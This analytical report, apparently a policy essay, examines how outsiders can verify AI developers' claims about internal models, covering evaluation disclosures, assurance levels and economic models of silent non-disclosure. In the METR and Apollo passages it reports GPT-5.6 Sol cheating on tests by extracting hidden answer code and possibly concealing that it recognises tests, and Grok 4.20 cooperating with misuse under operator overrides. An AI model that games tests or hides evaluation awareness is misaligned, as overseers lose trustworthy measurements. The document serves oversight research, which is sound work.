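Outsiders could still check the proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had released Lean versions of all ten, with no placeholders for missing steps. Anyone can run the checker without access to Astra. A mathematician then only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the problem OpenAI claims to have solved.

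In February, OpenAI had run a more informative exercise, described in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It tried an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians. Since OpenAI did not choose the problems and attempted every one, readers could count the failures. But the proofs were in ordinary mathematical language, so experts had to check them. In the challenge's second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees then reviewed 39 submissions, and at least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

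On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, so readers can be confident in those without having to trust OpenAI. Experts could start on the rest by checking a random sample. If they found no mistakes in a sample of 60, up to about 5% of the informal proofs could still be wrong.

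The number of manuscripts does not give the model's success rate, but Bloom's list allows a rough check because he drew it up before OpenAI published the manuscripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release, so OpenAI had published solutions to at most a quarter of the list. The check would be far more useful if OpenAI disclosed whether the model had failed on the other 51 problems or was never run on them.

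Human help is harder to measure. OpenAI said that people had used the model to turn its ten August arguments into manuscripts, but this does not show how much they steered the search. Anthropic revealed more about its use of Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Willison noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens and had instructed the model in its prompts not to look for "low hanging fruit". These details show that people had pushed the model towards harder problems.

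Some of these claims can be checked from the published result, while others require the model or records of how people used it.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A theorem is true | The Lean proof and its statement, or an expert's review |
| A cryptographic weakness exists | The published attack and the system it breaks |
| The model worked without human help | Prompts, full transcripts and a record of human edits |
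| The model usually succeeds | A list of all attempts, or access to the model |
| A solution costs a certain amount | Spending on failed attempts as well as successful ones |
| Customers can get the same result | The released model with its normal settings |

### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

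Another laboratory can test whether the enzymes work as described without using Claude, but that would not show how much Claude contributed. If the group is right about its earlier work, people had already identified the system as worth studying, which can be a large part of a discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar point about mathematics, where finding the right question is often harder than answering it.

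It also matters how the group's findings could have reached the work that Anthropic announced. What a user tells Claude in one conversation is not automatically available in another. The findings could have entered through a prompt, a document or later training, or the announced work could have grown out of the group's own sessions. Settling this would require dated transcripts from both sides and, if training is a possible route, Anthropic's training data records. A neutral biologist could review these under an NDA and publish a short account of what Claude had received and what it added.

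### Restricted access for customers

Anthropic limited all of Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, while OpenAI sold Astra widely and restricted only its most advanced cyber abilities. Google took a similar approach with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, giving vetted defenders a variant with looser safeguards, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI's approach leaves the public better informed. Anyone with a subscription can test Astra's writing, reasoning and ordinary programming, whereas outsiders could not test Mythos Preview at all. But the public cannot check either model's cyber results, including the perfect score that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test.

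It is less clear what these customers may say in public. OpenAI's 2025 contracts with outside testers treated unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. If customers signed similar terms, they would need permission to describe what a restricted model had done for them. The parties could also disagree about whether "unreleased" covers a model like Mythos Preview, which has customers but is not on general sale.

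Even a customer that is free to speak should wait if it uses the model to find a flaw in widely used software. It should tell the software's maintainers first and announce the flaw only after a fix is out, since an earlier announcement would help attackers. Once the fix is public, other specialists can confirm that the flaw was real by comparing the old and new code, without using the model.

Outside researchers would need the customer's records to judge how useful the model was. If it raised 60 alarms and 50 were real flaws, it would save security staff a great deal of work. If it raised 5,000 alarms to find the same 50 flaws, staff would have to reject 99 false alarms for every real one. The published fixes would look identical in both cases. Once the fixes are out, developers could let customers publish the number of alarms, confirmed flaws and hours of human work, because these figures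 would give attackers little help.

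## Judging a public report on a model nobody else can test

Readers who doubt a report on a released model can try the model themselves, but for an internal model they have only the report and whatever the evaluator discloses about its methods. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to publish enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model they can't use, so they need to examine the test's limits closely.

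### Six questions for the reader

1. Which model did the evaluators test, when, and with which safeguards? A product name is not enough, because developers use one name for several checkpoints.
2. What could the evaluators see and do? Compare this with what the conclusion requires. A claim that a model has no hidden aims, for example, needs more than the model's answers.
3. Who could stop the report or cut parts of it? Look for an approval right, and for a statement on whether redactions affected the conclusions.
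4. What did the developer refuse? If the report has no list of refused requests, there may still have been some.
5. Does the version now in use differ from the one tested? Check tools and safeguards as well as the checkpoint.
6. Which conclusions survive without the hidden evidence? Cross out everything the developer supplied in confidence and see what still supports each claim.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that answers most of these questions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains very little about the model's outside evaluators.

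| Question | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | xAI on Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, date and safeguards | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version; no testing dates | An "early snapshot"; no date or settings |
| Access | Both versions through an interface, raw chains of thought, a software guide, answers to a questionnaire | No details |
| Power to stop or cut the text | OpenAI had to approve the post | xAI wrote the card; no details of the evaluators' terms |
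| Refusals | No list | No list |
| Difference from the product | Same checkpoint, but safeguards may have changed before general release | Earlier checkpoint; no account of what changed |
| What survives | The finding that the model cheats; weak evidence on its limits | Nothing from the outside tests |

The main reason for caution about METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is that OpenAI had the right to approve the text. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone. But this understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

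The best-supported finding is that the model cheats. METR saw this in its own tests, for example when the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating also made METR's measurement of the model's time horizon unreliable. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual method, it got about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so quoting the 11 hours alone would be misleading.

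METR also concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Without the scores, the conclusion rests only on the trend, which can't rule out a sudden jump. Outsiders have been able to test the model since OpenAI put it on general sale in July, but they have to allow for differences in safeguards, since OpenAI said in its launch post that it had extensively tested both the models and their safeguards before general availability.

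METR argued that because OpenAI had caught and reported fairly overt misbehaviour, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This argument fails because it relies on incidents that OpenAI shared and can't account for behaviour that OpenAI had missed. The attack on Hugging Face came within weeks of METR's reassurance.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without writing this down. METR similarly said it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

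Readers can't answer the first question for Grok 4.20. xAI gave unnamed evaluators an early version to test for refusals and audit for deception and scheming, but published none of their findings. xAI's own results are more useful, partly because some are unflattering. On a public test of explicitly malicious tasks, the final model had a violation rate of 30%. When the operator's instructions overrode its usual ones, it cooperated with misuse 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. Customers can rerun the public benchmarks, but not under quite the same conditions, because xAI measured dangerous capabilities before it added safeguards.

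A developer can report what outside evaluators found without naming them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises outside tests of whether the model could help people with weapons. On chemical and biological risks, the testers found that the model might save trained users time but gave less trained users minimal help, and sometimes made things worse. On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. However, they had tested a "similar earlier version", and readers have to take Google DeepMind's word that the final model was not materially more capable. The company also writes "evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one organisation or several reached each conclusion.

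Evaluators could easily disclose more about the access developers refuse them. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. SecureBio commits to disclosing the configurations it tested, how long it had access, who paid, and whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Readers still need to know the terms of each evaluation, because the evaluator's general policy may not settle them. SecureBio says developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. But Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes about Anthropic's risk report, so it could block an unfavourable finding by withholding approval.

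### Four levels of assurance

The answers to the six questions help a reader decide how much confidence to place in a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe confidence in an audit's conclusions. They are different from the AL1 to AL3 labels used for dangerous-capability tests, which describe an evaluator's access. The paper's co-authors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have an interest in outside evaluation becoming standard.

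| Level | Typical work | What a reader may conclude from a good result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of tests on one system, plus some company documents | Standard methods found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; other models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work on one or more systems, with internal records and interviews | The company did what it claims in the areas sampled | Unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
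| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with full access to all models | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tries to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits this level because METR used an interface and relied partly on OpenAI's answers. A good result at AAL-1 is useful, but readers can learn very little from it about the company's other models. A developer may control its flagship product well while its staff use a research model with much broader permissions. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of overlooking such models "portfolio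 blindness".

A new tool or a relaxed filter can make an audited checkpoint more dangerous, so Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds.

The level of assurance matters most when an evaluator reports that it found nothing wrong. Bad results need less assurance. If evaluators defeat a safeguard during a three-week test, the safeguard has a flaw, even if they saw little else.

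At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one in use. They rely mainly on evidence they gather directly. METR's autumn 2026 study of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic had some of these features, but it was not an audit of Anthropic's safeguards.

Auditors at the two lower levels also assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them, so a favourable AAL-2 report can't rule out a hidden model. At AAL-3, auditors would account for the company's computing, so a large undisclosed training run should show up as missing computing time. AAL-4 adds several audit teams that work independently of each other, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing.

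Brundage and colleagues did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible when they wrote, but they thought investment might make both possible in 2027. They estimated very loosely that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest developers.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, citing financial auditing standards as a precedent. The public can do this only if someone discloses the refusal.

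### How silent exit distorts the results

Silent exit, which METR allowed in its four-company pilot, can make a problem look much rarer than it is.

Suppose 100 companies take part in an evaluation and 20 of them have a damaging finding. Half of those 20 leave unseen. Of the 90 companies that remain, 10 have a damaging finding, so readers see a rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. In general, if a share d of companies has a damaging finding and a share x of those companies leaves, readers see:

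observed share = d(1 − x) / (1 − dx)

If 20% of companies have damaging findings and nine in ten of those companies leave while all the others stay, the observed share falls to 2.4%. If all the companies with damaging findings leave, it falls to zero. If companies without damaging findings were equally likely to leave, the observed share would stay at 20%, because the distortion comes from bad results making companies more likely to leave.

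Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many companies left. An observed rate of 11% is accurate if none left, but if nine in ten of the companies with damaging findings left, the true rate would be 56%.

The evaluator could help readers a great deal by publishing how many companies started and how many left, without naming them. If 100 had started and 10 had left, readers could work out that between 10% and 20% of the original group had damaging findings. With only a handful of leading developers, readers might guess which ones had left, but combining the counts from several rounds of evaluations would make that harder.

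### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is and chooses whether to tell buyers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed why buyers should treat silence as bad news. The argument applies when everyone knows that the seller has the information and could prove it at no cost.

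Suppose an evaluator gives each developer's model a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely and higher scores better. If no developer published its score, readers would expect an average of 50, so developers with scores above 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then expect the silent developers to average 25, so those with scores above 25 would publish too. The next average would be 12.5, and the process would continue until readers assumed that a silent developer had scored zero.

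Silence suggests a bad score only when the silent party is free to publish. Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, good or bad, so its silence about those models will not be evidence of a bad score.

The argument is also weaker if publishing harms the developer. Suppose publishing a score helps competitors, which hurts the developer as much as losing five points would. Developers with scores below 10 would then stay silent, and readers should expect those scores to average 5. A developer with a score of exactly 10 would do equally well either way, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 5, the same score readers would expect if it stayed silent. So a real trade secret can explain some silence, but in this example it does not explain why a developer would hide a score above 10.

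### When there may be no result to hide

Readers often don't know whether anyone has tested an internal model. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In one, investors can't be sure the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

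The same reasoning shows which safety scores developers would withhold, under these assumptions:

- There is a 50% chance that a test took place, and this chance does not depend on how safe the model is.
- If a test took place, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely.
- A developer can publish its true score at no cost. It can't publish a false one, and it can't prove that no test took place.
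- Developers want readers to expect as high a score as possible, and readers know all of this.

Let t be the score that readers expect from a silent developer. A developer whose score is above t does better by publishing it, and one whose score is below t does better by staying silent. The silent group therefore includes all the untested developers, whose models would score 50 on average. It also includes the tested developers with scores below t. These make up a fraction t/100 of the tested half, and their average score is t/2. For readers' expectations to be correct, t must equal the average of the whole silent group:

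t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

Multiplying out gives:

t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0

t = 100 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 41.4

Developers therefore withhold every score below about 41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 would have untested models, 293 would publish their scores and 207 would hide low ones. About 29% of the silent developers would be hiding a low score, but readers couldn't tell which ones. The published scores would average 71, compared with 50 for all tested models. Someone who read only the published reports would think the models were much safer than they are.

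The threshold depends on how likely readers think it is that a test took place. If that probability is q, the threshold is:

t = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If readers are 90% sure that a test took place, the threshold falls to about 24, and at 99% it falls to about 9. When they are certain, it reaches zero, as Grossman and Milgrom found.

Disclosing that a test took place therefore matters even if the result stays secret. For example, a developer whose model scored 30 benefits from staying silent if readers are unsure whether anyone tested the model, because they assume a score of 41. If the evaluator announces that it has tested the model, readers will assume a much lower score if the result is then withheld, so the developer does better by publishing the 30. Anthropic accepted some of this pressure to publish when it let METR say that a review of its sabotage report was under way.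 Silent exit removes the pressure by letting a developer hide the test as well as the result.

The announcement should also say whether the test produced a usable result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces only good results, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was inconclusive. If METR had announced the test and then published nothing, readers might have wrongly suspected that it had found something alarming.

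In its Grok 4.20 card, xAI disclosed a test but not the result, which gives some reason to suspect that the findings were unflattering. The evidence is weak, though, because a contract may have restricted publication, or xAI may have thought the results no longer applied to the final model. xAI could have removed much of the doubt by giving its reason in a sentence.

The least realistic assumption is that whether a model gets tested is unrelated to how safe it is. A developer that expects a bad score may avoid the test, so readers should not assume that an untested model is of average safety. They would need to know whether the developer turned down an offer of testing, and that information would usually have to come from the evaluator.

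When a developer publishes no results from outside tests of an internal model, readers usually can't tell whether the developer is hiding a bad result or never allowed a test. California's disclosure rules on outside evaluators reduce this uncertainty only for models that large developers release.
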